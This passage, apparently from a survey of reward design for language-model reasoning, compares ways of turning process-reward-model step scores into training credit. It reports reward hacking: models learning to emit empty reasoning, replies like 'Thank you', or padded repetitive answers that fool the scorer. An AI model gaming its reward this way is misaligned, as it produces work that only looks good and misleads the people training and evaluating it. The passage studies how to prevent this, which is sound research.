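| Step reward | A, including 1 for the answer | B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 3.7 | 7.2 |
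| Sum of the changes between scores | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Sum of score minus 0.8, with positive values set to 0 | 1.0 | −3.4 |
| Lowest score | 1.9 | 0.4 |

Only the plain sum gives B the higher score, because each empty step adds 0.5. A progress reward gives no more for ten empty steps than for one. The third rule penalizes a weak step and gives no bonus for a good one. Gao and colleagues proposed this rule and another based on differences between neighbouring scores, and report that both stabilized training on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

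Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, base credit on the lowest step score rather than the sum. Suppose four steps score +0.8, +0.6, −0.5 and +0.4. Adding each step's score to all later ones gives credits of +1.3, +0.5, −0.1 and +0.4, which encourages the first two steps even though they lead to a mistake. Their method gives −0.5 to every step up to and including the worst one, and 0 to the last step.

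In one set of experiments, the opening steps of solutions often contained general thinking, which the process reward model scored highly. When credit was based on the sum of step rewards, the model being trained learned to think without solving the problem, and training collapsed at training step 25. Adding a correctness reward on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. When credit was based on the minimum step reward, training remained stable for more than 200 training steps and reached a given accuracy in about 30 percent of the updates needed with a correctness reward.

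But it only delayed the exploitation. At about step 270, the model began giving empty or irrelevant responses such as "Thank you", which contain no mistake for the process reward model to detect. With correctness rewards on a tenth of the problems, minimum-based credit avoided this, and average accuracy rose from 49.3 to 53.3 percent on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. All of that gain comes from one small benchmark, and the average over the other four differs by only 0.6 points. The combination was also best on two other base models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points.

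Even correctness rewards didn't always keep training from collapsing. In a run with doubled process rewards, the model started producing long, repetitive responses that still contained the right answer. The answer checker accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Letting the outcome decide when process counts

A more direct safeguard is to reward good reasoning only when the answer is correct. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes one such method for programming, Posterior-GRPO, which makes the reward for reasoning depend on whether the program runs successfully.

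Tan and colleagues apply the idea to mathematics. They normalize correctness over all responses to a problem, normalize the reasoning scores over only the correct responses, and add the two, so a wrong answer gets no reward for elaborate reasoning. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on Olympiad problems reached 51.3 percent. Outcome-only GRPO peaked at 46.3 percent and later fell to 43.0. Across five models and six benchmarks, the method did better in 28 of 30 comparisons.

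Multiplying correctness by the reasoning score also gives wrong answers no reward, but it reached only 46.7 percent. The two methods produce the same advantages when every response to a problem is correct, so the difference must come from groups with both right and wrong answers, where separate normalization gives reasoning quality more influence.

This can make training slightly discourage correct answers. If three of four answers are correct and have reasoning scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, their total advantages are +1.65, −0.08 and −0.08, while the wrong answer gets −1.50. Each response still gets one advantage for all its tokens, so the method's success supports separate normalization and conditioning on the outcome, not denser feedback.

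*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores from a process reward model only when every sampled answer is wrong. Outcome-only GRPO has nothing to learn from in that case.

Their experiments make it possible to separate this gate from step-level credit. The table gives the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model over six benchmarks, where outcome-only GRPO scored 24.8 percent:

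| Use of step scores | On every problem | Only when all answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied into one score per response | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Added from each step onward | 21.7% | 27.8% |

Step-level credit was much less harmful than a single combined score without the gate, but added only 1.1 points once the gate was in place. Deciding when to trust the process reward model therefore mattered more than applying its scores to individual steps. About two thirds of the full method's gain over GRPO comes from one benchmark.

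The gate doesn't remove the incentive to add steps. Suppose two wrong responses both start with three steps that score 0.8 each, and one then adds five empty steps that score 0.3 each. The rewards from the first step onward sum to 2.4 in the short response and 3.9 in the padded one. Agrawal and colleagues prove that their advantages don't change if all these sums for a problem are shifted or scaled together, but padding one response changes only that response's sums.

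All these safeguards require an answer that a program can check. Safety and helpfulness usually can't be checked this way, so the outcome reward meant to guard against errors in the step scores often comes from another fallible judge. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that models can also reach correct answers through faulty logic, so checking the answer doesn't fully check the reasoning.

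### How a dense reward drowns a sparse one

When the rewards for two goals are added together, frequent scores for one can overwhelm an occasional score for the other. Suppose a judge scores each of 20 steps for helpfulness, and a safety check at the end gives 1 to a safe response and 0 to an unsafe one. If the step scores are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.45. If 98 percent of responses are safe, the safety score has a standard deviation of only 0.14.

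The covariance formula applied earlier to SEAR shows that training on the total makes safety worse when the correlation between the safety score and the helpfulness sum is below about −0.31 (−0.14/0.45). With 100 steps, the helpfulness sum has a standard deviation of 1, so the threshold moves to −0.14. A much milder conflict between helpfulness and safety is then enough to make safety worse, even though both judges still score the same way.

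The number of scores matters here only because it makes their sum vary more. Dividing the sum by a fixed number or normalizing each objective separately would restore the balance. Separate normalization still leaves the gap that DARA partly corrects, because only 15 percent of groups of eight responses contain both safe and unsafe ones, while the helpfulness scores differ in almost every group.

Routing keeps the two rewards separate, but a short segment can still have too little influence. If training averages the update over all tokens, a 100-token answer after 2,000 tokens of reasoning gets less than 5 percent of the weight. Xu and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the critique advantage by the ratio of total tokens to critique tokens. In this example, the same correction would multiply the answer's advantage by 21, along with any errors in its score, so a short segment needs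 an especially reliable judge.
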